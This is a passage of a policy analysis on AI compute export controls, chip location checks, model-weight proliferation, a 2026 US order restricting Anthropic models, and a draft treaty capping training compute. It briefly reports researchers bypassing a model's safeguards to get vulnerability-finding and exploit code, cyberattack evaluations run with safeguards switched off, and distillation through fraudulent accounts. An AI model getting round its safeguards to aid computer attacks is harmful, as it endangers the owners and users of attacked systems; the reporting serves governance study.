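In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) put the combined share of the United States and China at about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI systems. Using public information on about 500 large AI computing clusters, the research group Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance and China about 15 per cent. The survey covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese owners had become more secretive, so China's true share could be higher.

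A fivefold American lead does not prove that the controls worked, because American companies also spent far more on data centres. The best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have still gone on producing strong models, so the controls have failed if the aim was to keep China from developing advanced AI at all. They have probably had a substantial effect in keeping Chinese companies short of computing power.

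### Chips that report where they are

A government could monitor chips after sale if each one could prove its location. The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key built into its hardware, so that no other chip can answer for it. If the answer arrives after *t* seconds, the chip's distance *d* from the server can be no more than

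*d = c·t / 2*

where *c* is the speed of light, 300 kilometres per millisecond. An answer after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing could not answer a server in Singapore in less than about 30 milliseconds. An owner can delay the answer and make the chip seem further away, but nothing can make it seem closer.

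The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks for AI chips. The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require them for exported AI chips. In December 2025 Nvidia described monitoring software, optional for customers, that could show a chip's location. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate a year later that the company had deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

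If location-reporting software is optional, most of the customers who run it will be honest. A compulsory check would work better even if smugglers disabled it, because officials would have a reason to ask the owner of a chip that stopped responding where it was. Like the visits to exported supercomputers, though, the check would show where a chip is but not how it is being used.

Foreign buyers may also object. In July 2025 China's Internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a hidden means of tracking or disabling it, citing American proposals for location checks. Nvidia denied that it did. If customers believe that the American government can track or disable a chip, some will prefer a worse chip without that risk.

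### A trained model is a file

The chips that train a model are hard to make and hard to move secretly, but the finished model is easy to copy and easy to move secretly. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips for roughly two months. The weights take up about 700 gigabytes, and one server with eight H200s can run them, so a person who downloads the model needs less than 1/250 as many chips as DeepSeek used to train it.

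Larger models don't change this much. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. It has 2.8 trillion weights, or parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes if stored at four bits each. Copying them over a one-gigabit Internet connection takes about three hours, and two eight-chip servers could hold them in memory.

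A government cannot recall a trained model's weights once they are public, just as it could not recall PGP. A large model is slightly easier to contain than encryption software because it won't run on a home computer. But it can run on sixteen chips, which are hard to find in such a small quantity, and many companies and universities already have that many.

Most companies with the strongest models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the Internet, so someone would have to steal such a model before copying it. The Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of these closed models only if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights, much as the encryption rules of 2000 made an exception for open-source code. A stricter American rule would not have stopped Moonshot or DeepSeek from publishing their weights.

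The protection that closed models provide depends on how quickly open ones catch up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In December 2026 the best open models, most of them Chinese, were still some months behind.

An average of this kind hides large differences between tasks. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes that test AI models assessed Kimi K3's skill at attacking computers. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

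| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of a browser component through 41 known flaws | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same help from them. The gap between what an attacker can get from the two kinds of model is therefore smaller than it appears in the table. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap is real but narrowing, and that such attacks on a weakly defended network are no longer limited to a few closed models.

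### Learning from another model's answers

Followers stay close partly because of distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student's developer does not need the teacher's weights. It collects many of the teacher's answers, including worked reasoning if possible, and trains the student to produce similar ones.

When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it also reported a test of how much this can save. It took an open model with 32 billion parameters and trained it to reason by trial and error, as it had trained R1. That model solved 47 per cent of the problems on a difficult American mathematics contest. DeepSeek then trained another copy of the same starting model on some 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked answers, and that copy solved about 73 per cent. The cheaper method produced the better small model because DeepSeek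 had already done the expensive part, discovering how to reason well, when it trained R1.

A company that sells access to a closed model therefore gives competitors some material for training their own models with every answer. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Companies can look for such accounts and close them, but they can't stop selling answers altogether.

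Distillation is limited because a student model usually learns only the skills its examples cover, and it needs a good starting model, which still takes a great deal of computing power to train. It also relies on existing models, so it helps a follower catch up more than it helps anyone take the lead. The chip controls are based on the assumption that a country short of chips will fall behind, and distillation limits how far behind it falls.

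### The June 2026 order

The American government first restricted access to particular trained models through a Commerce Department order that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026. Just three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners who defend computer networks.

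According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, but the government did not publish it.

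The reason for the directive was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the weakness. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow and that other public models could do the same. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt the release of new models.

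Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a later test of that claim. The company gave the task to several less capable models, and many of them found the same weaknesses. It tested eight models on writing the attack code, and all of them succeeded, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in the result and chose the tests, but the government has not published any evidence against it. If the result is right, the foreign availability argument applies again, because the order withheld nothing from foreign attackers that a Chinese model did not already offer. The argument is harder to apply to Mythos, which has weaker safeguards and which Anthropic itself says finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model.

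The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a specific transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, officials had often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one that covered every foreigner.

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

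Both grounds were open to challenge. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the order applied to Canadians. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the Internet was not an export if no code was transferred, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. A secret letter that takes effect immediately gives officials even more discretion than the encryption rules that Bernstein challenged.

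The department began easing the order on 26 June, when it let selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos. It withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that "a license is no longer required" for either model.

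Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company also agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious use.

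The order was poorly targeted, but it did cut off access. Within hours, nobody outside Anthropic could use either model. The government never came close to achieving this with PGP. The order worked because the weights had stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled or could close. If a company had already published its weights, the same letter would not have affected people who had downloaded them. European politicians called the American power a "kill switch", and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest open-weight models as one way for other countries to protect themselves against it. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

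## How a falling limit on training compute could become unenforceable

Unlike chip export controls, which limit what one country can buy from another, a compute cap would limit what any country may do with the chips it already has. The most detailed plan for a cap is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to build it safely. They think that building it with anything like today's methods could lead to human extinction. They considered the plan technically sufficient for the AI of 2025, but warned that further progress would weaken it and that governments were not yet willing to adopt it.

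### What the treaty would require

The rules depend on the size of the training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, and approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The last rule would let people keep using the models they already have but not retrain them on a large scale to make them more capable. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody can take back the ones whose weights are public.

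For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would hand over its code, its training data and an estimate of the operations needed. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing at the site. One explanatory note in the paper mentions reporting without approval, but the draft text requires approval. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Officials could make exceptions for activities they considered safe, such as work on self-driving cars or medical technology.

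Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility and list its chips in a register. The register would provide the starting inventory that American export officials never had. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and visits to check that the chips were running old models rather than training new ones. Officials would also track new chips from the factory onwards. If a government suspected a hidden site, it could ask for an inspection at 24 hours' notice, and as a last resort the treaty would permit sabotage or military strikes.

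The figure of 16 is a compromise. Very few individuals own that much hardware, so the rule would leave hobbyists alone, but small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They accept that a limit of 16 would be hard to enforce and might still have to fall to eight.

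The hardware limit supports the main ban fairly well, since sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. It gives much less support to the ban on further training. By their estimate, the same cluster could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so it would reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks.

A technical body would propose changes to all these limits. If waiting would create a security risk, its director could lower a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Either government could therefore restore the old limit after thirty days by refusing to approve the lower one. The old limit would then allow more capable models as training grew more efficient.

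### How fast training becomes more efficient

Barnett, who also worked on the treaty, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over three years, the lower rate reduces the requirement 27-fold and the higher one 216,000-fold. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things.

The lower figure comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 comparison of hundreds of language models. The highest comes from a 2025 post by Scher, with "catch-up" progress in its title. The term suggests a measure of how quickly later developers match a level that others have already reached. Later developers can copy published methods and train on the leader's answers, so they should move faster than the leader did. If that is what the figure measures, it is probably too high for a capability that nobody has reached yet, because there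 is no leader to copy. It may be a better guide for capabilities that existed before the cap began.

Estimates also depend on whether they count better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while newer model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the usual low estimate of threefold a year. But the models were tiny, the tests were relatively easy, and Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models.

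Size matters a great deal. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce this by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its improvements with older methods to see how much extra compute it needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. A modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, the older design it replaced. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested still left the total gain below 100-fold.

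They found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of training, from 7.9-fold at a low standard of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2017, it was about 77-fold. When they extrapolated all their results to 2023 budgets, the total gain was 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of this came from the switch to the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between larger models and more data.

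An old idea can therefore look like continuing progress. Leading developers increased their training budgets about fourfold each year, so the transformer's advantage over earlier architectures kept growing, even in years when nobody improved it. If a cap stopped budgets from growing, this part of the measured gain would stop too. The argument's weakness is that it extrapolates a long way, from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters to current models with hundreds of billions or more.

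Estimates of how fast efficiency improves can depend heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of one series of increasingly large models improves by 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer. An annual rate is hard to interpret unless its source also gives the baseline and the size of the training runs.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and the figures point to much faster recent progress. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the data and found that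 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

These figures do not directly measure efficiency, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, instead attributes the steep line to a backlog of research at OpenAI, which had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that followed as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the line should soon flatten. Less than a year of data from one company cannot show which explanation is right, so it would be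 rash to multiply the older estimates by seven.

### When sixteen chips would be enough

A simple calculation shows how much the rate matters. An H100 has a top speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If training achieves 40 per cent of that, sixteen H100s perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. Suppose that a dangerous model would need 10²⁷ FLOP today, which is 5,000 times as much. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, it comes within reach of the sixteen chips after *t* years, where

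*t = ln(5,000) / ln(g)*

That is about 7.8 years if efficiency improves 3 times a year, 3.7 years at 10 times, and 2.1 years at 60 times. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to train the model in one year:

| Years from now | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 | 27,000 | 8,000 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 8,900 | 800 | 22 |
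| 4 | 990 | 8 | less than 1 |
| 6 | 110 | less than 1 | less than 1 |
| 8 | 12 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

Enforcement would become difficult before the cluster shrank to sixteen chips. At the slowest of the three rates, the cluster would be easy to find for the first year or two. By the fourth year it would have shrunk to about 1,000 chips, and Scher and colleagues are unsure that governments could find a cluster of that size.

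The 10²⁴ limit would fail sooner if nobody lowered it. The compute needed for a dangerous run would drop below the limit after 6.3, 3.0 or 1.7 years, depending on how fast efficiency improved, and inspectors would then have to recognise the dangerous run among the ones they could approve. If officials lowered the limit in step with efficiency, it would reach 10²², the level below which the treaty requires no oversight, in a little over four years even if efficiency only tripled each year.

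The starting figure of 10²⁷ is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that efficiency improves at a constant rate under the cap, that the gains carry over to small clusters, that sixteen chips have enough memory to train the model, and that nobody runs them for longer than a year or combines several clusters. Some of these assumptions make the dates too early and others make them too late.

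If the starting requirement were 10²⁶ instead, the cap would last 5.7, 2.7 or 1.5 years, depending on the rate. If it were 10²⁸, the cap would last 9.8, 4.7 or 2.6 years. A tenfold error in the starting requirement therefore changes the answer by about two years at most, while the choice of rate changes it by nearly six. At the rate of 1.9 times a year implied by Patel and Han's small models, the cap would last 13 to 14 years.

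Tightening the hardware limit does not help for long either. Reducing it from sixteen H100s to one would add about 2.5 years at the slowest of the three rates and eight months at the fastest. Governments would then be trying to monitor single chips, which would also be getting cheaper. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* puts the annual growth in computing power per dollar at a factor of about 1.3. At that rate, the price of hardware equivalent to sixteen H100s would fall from $500,000 in 2025 to about $65,000 after 7.8 years.

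### Limiting loss instead of operations

A limit on capability would not have to be lowered over time. Scher and colleagues would prefer one, but before training a model, nobody can confidently predict what it will be able to do, so they chose to limit the number of training operations instead.

When OpenAI published its figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would agree on these limits and cross each one only after they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. A more efficient algorithm would not loosen such a limit, because the limit applies to the result of training, not the compute used.

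In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan also pointed out that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve problems, write code and behave well. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Developers who had reached the limit would have a reason to put more effort into that stage, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

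A treaty limiting loss would also be harder to verify than one limiting compute. An inspector can estimate the maximum number of operations a data centre could have performed from its chips and how long they have been running, but measuring loss requires testing the model. A limit on loss could therefore help companies that want to slow down together, but would do little to expose a secret project.

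### Whether a cap would slow the research that erodes it

Researchers need computing power to test new ideas, so a cap might slow the progress that threatens it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* tests this on 36 innovations used in pretraining two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Its author, Barnett, used the original papers to estimate how much compute each innovation took. About half would have been possible if researchers had been limited to the number of operations OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Some of these were only faster ways to do the same calculation, so they could be tested without training a whole model.

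All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips. Sixteen H100s could repeat them in under two hours, and the draft treaty would let anyone do a training run with 250 times as much compute without telling the authorities.

These estimates cover only pretraining, and they leave out failed experiments, later tests on larger models, and anything companies kept secret. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully, so more than half of the innovations might have survived.

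The compute used to develop each innovation was also rising by about 2.5 times a year. If that continued to 2028, the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP (the FLOP figure excludes innovations that take almost no operations). The treaty would not allow anyone to use that much compute without supervision. A cap might therefore hinder future research more than the historical record suggests, though some of the rise probably occurred because researchers had more compute available, not because they needed more.

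Gundlach and colleagues give a stronger reason to expect a slowdown. Barnett counts every innovation equally, but in their reconstruction two changes produced most of the gain, and both helped more in larger training runs. A researcher limited to small runs might see only a modest improvement and drop the idea. Small experiments can also mislead. Under an influential rule from 2020, developers were supposed to use most of their extra compute for larger models and relatively little for more data. The rule was wrong, partly because the models used to derive it were too small, and correcting it produced a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute budgets.

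The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The transformer accounts for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, but inventing it took little compute, and it was already better in small runs. A strict cap in 2016 would probably not have prevented its invention, but could have delayed the discovery of how much it helped. This suggests that a cap would slow progress without stopping it. If a cap reduced the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2, sixteen chips would be enough after 12.3 years instead of 7.8. Nobody has measured how large the reduction would be.

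### Training across sites and research by AI

The example assumes that sixteen chips work alone, but developers are learning to train one model on hardware in many places. Barnett cites a 2026 project that trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the Internet. The treaty would treat chips that work together, wherever they are, as a single cluster. Combining small clusters would therefore be illegal, but enforcing that rule would be much harder than finding a large data centre.

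If ten clusters could cooperate without losing any speed, the dates in the example would be 2.1, 1.0 or 0.6 years earlier. Real networks would lose some speed, so the effect would be smaller. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, asking Internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or relying on intelligence agencies. Most of these measures would mean watching more people who had done nothing wrong, and a capable government might still evade them.

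AI systems that do research are a more serious problem for a cap on training, because they can search for better algorithms on existing chips without anyone training a new model. The treaty would let people keep running existing models, partly because in August 2025 these did not obviously seem capable of speeding up AI research much.

That assumption is now much weaker. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, in an argument about this figure summarised in METR's *Notes* (2026), argues that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have more than doubled the productivity of the company's individual researchers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to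 measure. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

Work on training data may be especially easy to automate. Patel and Han report researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in data look like things an automated researcher could find by trial and error, training models on different datasets and comparing the results. But such experiments still take compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the benefits of the most valuable ideas appear only in large runs, a cap would hold back automated researchers as well as human ones.

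Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can do much of the work of AI development, governments have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. They expect this to be far more invasive than controlling training alone. A frontier model can run on a few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor small clusters from the start, rather than only after years of efficiency gains. They would also have to tell forbidden research from ordinary programming, which is much harder than telling whether a data centre is training a model.

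### The case for acting early

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and groups them by how hard they would be to reverse. Four are reversible, including a refusal by governments to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to owners nobody can trace, although governments can buy back or confiscate chips. Five would be almost impossible to reverse, including the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model and continued algorithmic progress, since governments cannot make researchers forget a better algorithm.

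Barnett also argues that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so it is better to act early. But this reasoning would support acting immediately in any year, whatever the state of the technology. It is a better argument for modest precautions than for a worldwide ban. Most of what Barnett proposes for now is fairly modest: locating existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and encouraging small customers to rent chips in large data centres instead of buying their own.

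These steps would make a cap easier to introduce but would not stop training from becoming more efficient. Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some research if they wanted restraint to last more than a few months.

### Restricting the research itself

Governments could try to slow this erosion by restricting research. The draft treaty would restrict research into training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research into training outside monitored facilities, approaches to AI other than machine learning, more efficient AI chips, and better ways of manufacturing them. Some of this work could continue under supervision, and the rest would be illegal to carry out, fund, teach or publish. Scher and colleagues cite the "born secret" doctrine for nuclear weapon data as a precedent.

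In this example, the restrictions would have to hold efficiency gains to about 1.5 times a year for the cap to last twenty years, and to 1.3 times a year for it to last thirty. Both rates are well below the usual low estimate of three times a year, and a single breakthrough could use up much of the margin. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone improved efficiency by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

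Ending publication would probably have a large effect. Of the seventeen innovations Barnett counted in DeepSeek-V3, twelve came from outside DeepSeek. Without other people's papers, the company would have had to rediscover those twelve or do without them. Most researchers also want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban could slow the field considerably even if some people broke it.

Freezing chip design through restrictions on research would also help enforcement, because more efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which makes a hidden cluster harder to find. Faster chips would not let anyone exceed the limit legally, since the treaty measures hardware by its computing power. The treaty would let the council limit how many AI chips factories make each year as well. Neither measure would stop algorithms from improving on existing chips.

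To enforce the research ban, officials would interview people who had worked in restricted fields, track where they lived and worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A large government could monitor that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, the most important hardware companies employ around a million, and millions more know the basics. Wider monitoring would increasingly cover people with no connection to dangerous work.

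The ban would also expose scientists to pressure from their own governments. An authoritarian government could use the duty to monitor researchers as an excuse to watch its critics, and a researcher who changed jobs or moved abroad might come under suspicion. The treaty would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, but it has no comparable protection for a researcher whom officials wrongly suspect.

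Inspectors would also see the training data for medium-sized runs, which could include medical records, bank details and trade secrets. The draft requires inspectors to log their access and forbids them to remove the data from the site. Those safeguards would reduce the risk of a leak, but foreign officials would still be looking through patients' and customers' records.

The restrictions would also hinder science unrelated to superintelligence. The draft permits and encourages AI for particular purposes, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs and modelling the climate. But a laboratory that needed more than 10²² FLOP for one of these could use only approved techniques, and would need permission from Washington and Beijing unless officials had made an exception. New methods are often useful both for training general models and for scientific work such as biology. The restrictions on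 chip manufacturing would affect even more fields. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so a ban on improving AI chips could hold back phones and scientific computers.

Scher and colleagues also admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers. A narrower definition would do less damage, but it could miss a new approach that needed far less compute than current methods. Such an approach would be the greatest threat to the cap and the hardest to detect. They think it might take only a few researchers and commonly available hardware, so inspectors would have no large data centre to look for.

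## What separates the controls that lasted from those that did not

Know-how improved in all of the older cases, yet some of the controls are still in force and others are gone. The table below compares five things governments have tried to control on six properties that might explain the difference. It lists AI chips and model weights separately because a control on one can leave the other unaffected. As *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) pointed out soon after the first American chip rules, export controls on hardware may stop someone training a large model, but they do not necessarily stop anyone running or adapting a model whose weights are available.

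| | Fissile material | Encryption software | Supercomputers | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a scarce physical input? | Yes | No | Yes in the 1980s, hardly by 2000 | Yes, for now | Only for training, not for copying |
| Does the minimum useful amount fall as know-how improves? | Barely | No input to measure | Yes | Yes, quickly | One copy is enough |
| Can outsiders detect use? | Reactors yes, centrifuge plants rarely | No | Only by visiting, and then poorly | Large data centres yes, small clusters hardly | No |
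| How large is ordinary civilian demand? | Small for weapons-grade uranium | Small until the 1990s, then huge | Small for the machines, huge for their parts | Huge | Huge |
| Can people copy the finished product? | No | Yes | No, but they can build a cluster | No | Yes |
| Do major states agree on the danger? | Largely, about new nuclear powers | No | Partly | Only the United States and some allies | No |
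| What happened to the controls? | In force for over fifty years, with nine nuclear-armed states | Mostly dropped in 2000 | Limit raised 974-fold in ten years | Tightened in 2023, partly loosened in 2026 | None on published weights |

Some of these entries are judgements. For example, plutonium has more civilian uses than weapons-grade uranium, and "partly" in the supercomputer column means the United States and Japan cooperated for about ten years while CoCom fell apart.

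### Copying, demand and the amount needed

The best evidence that ease of copying affects whether controls last comes from the nuclear case. The United States tried to stop both bomb designs and bomb material from spreading, and the danger was the same for both. The designs got out through libraries and eventually newspapers, while most of the material stayed where it was. The ease of copying information can explain this difference, but how much governments cared can't.

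But supercomputer controls loosened even though nobody could copy a supercomputer. The main cause was civilian demand. Once supercomputers and ordinary computers shared the same processors, the government had to keep raising its limit or start requiring licenses for home computers. The timing for encryption also fits this explanation, since those controls were easy to keep while few people wanted to encrypt anything.

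Demand affects what kind of control a government can keep, as well as how long the control lasts. Governments can withhold weapons-grade uranium because hardly any civilians need it, but power stations need low-enriched uranium, so governments let companies sell it and have inspectors count it. Demand for AI chips is more like demand for low-enriched uranium, but no inspectorate counts the chips.

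The minimum useful amount stays nearly fixed only for fissile material. Centrifuges made enrichment cheap and easy to hide, but a bomb's worth of uranium still takes the same separative work. In the earlier example, a small plant needed about 13 months to do that work, starting from natural uranium. If the work required had fallen threefold every year, a common low estimate for AI training, the same plant would need less than two days after five years, which is too fast for inspectors who aim to notice a diversion within a month.

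Detection from outside seems to matter less if inspectors can get inside. Nuclear safeguards survived the arrival of the centrifuge partly because inspectors could enter declared plants. But officials who visited exported supercomputers could find the machines but not tell what they were calculating, and data centres pose a similar problem. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) reports Baker's more hopeful argument that checking an AI agreement need not be harder than checking some nuclear ones if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

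Agreement between major states helps, but it is hard to treat as a separate cause, because governments tend to agree when a control suits them. Hatz summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping other states from getting the bomb. A much more ambitious plan had failed in 1946, when only one of them had the bomb. Many works in the review also stress that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to produce a shared view of the danger. But political agreement can change much faster than the physics of a bomb, so this row is the most likely to look different in a few years.

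### Whether chips are like uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare the production chains for enriched uranium and AI models. Miners dig up uranium ore, a mill turns it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and a plant enriches it. For AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model. Both chains are slow and expensive, and each has a numerical measure of quality, such as the enrichment level of uranium or a chip's operations per watt. Chip supply is in some ways more concentrated than nuclear supply. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company.

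They also correct their own analogy in a footnote. Training does not use up a chip. The chip does the processing, so it corresponds to a centrifuge, a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant, and the trained model corresponds to enriched uranium.

In the nuclear system, export officials restrict the machines and inspectors count the material that comes out of them. With AI, only the machines can be controlled in this way, because the output is a file. The closest nuclear precedent for chip controls is therefore the export controls on centrifuges, which worked less well than the controls on fissile material. They delayed buyers by years but did not stop Pakistan, whose supplier then sold the designs to others.

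Sastry and colleagues state other limits. Chips are not radioactive, so the detectors that can find some nuclear material at a port cannot find them. A powerful model also has many more uses than enriched uranium. Most seriously, published weights let a person with moderate expertise skip the training, whereas a published bomb design rarely gets anyone a bomb. They also suggest that controls on computing power may influence when a capability spreads and to whom, but not whether it spreads. By that standard, a control that delays the spread by a few years has worked if governments use the time to prepare.

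*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. It cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between a model's training compute and its performance on standard tests, and compares this to how the amount of fissile material affects a bomb's yield. But the compute needed to reach a given level of performance can fall while this correlation holds. If all developers become three times as efficient each year, those with the most chips will still build the best models, but matching last year's best result will take only a third of the compute.

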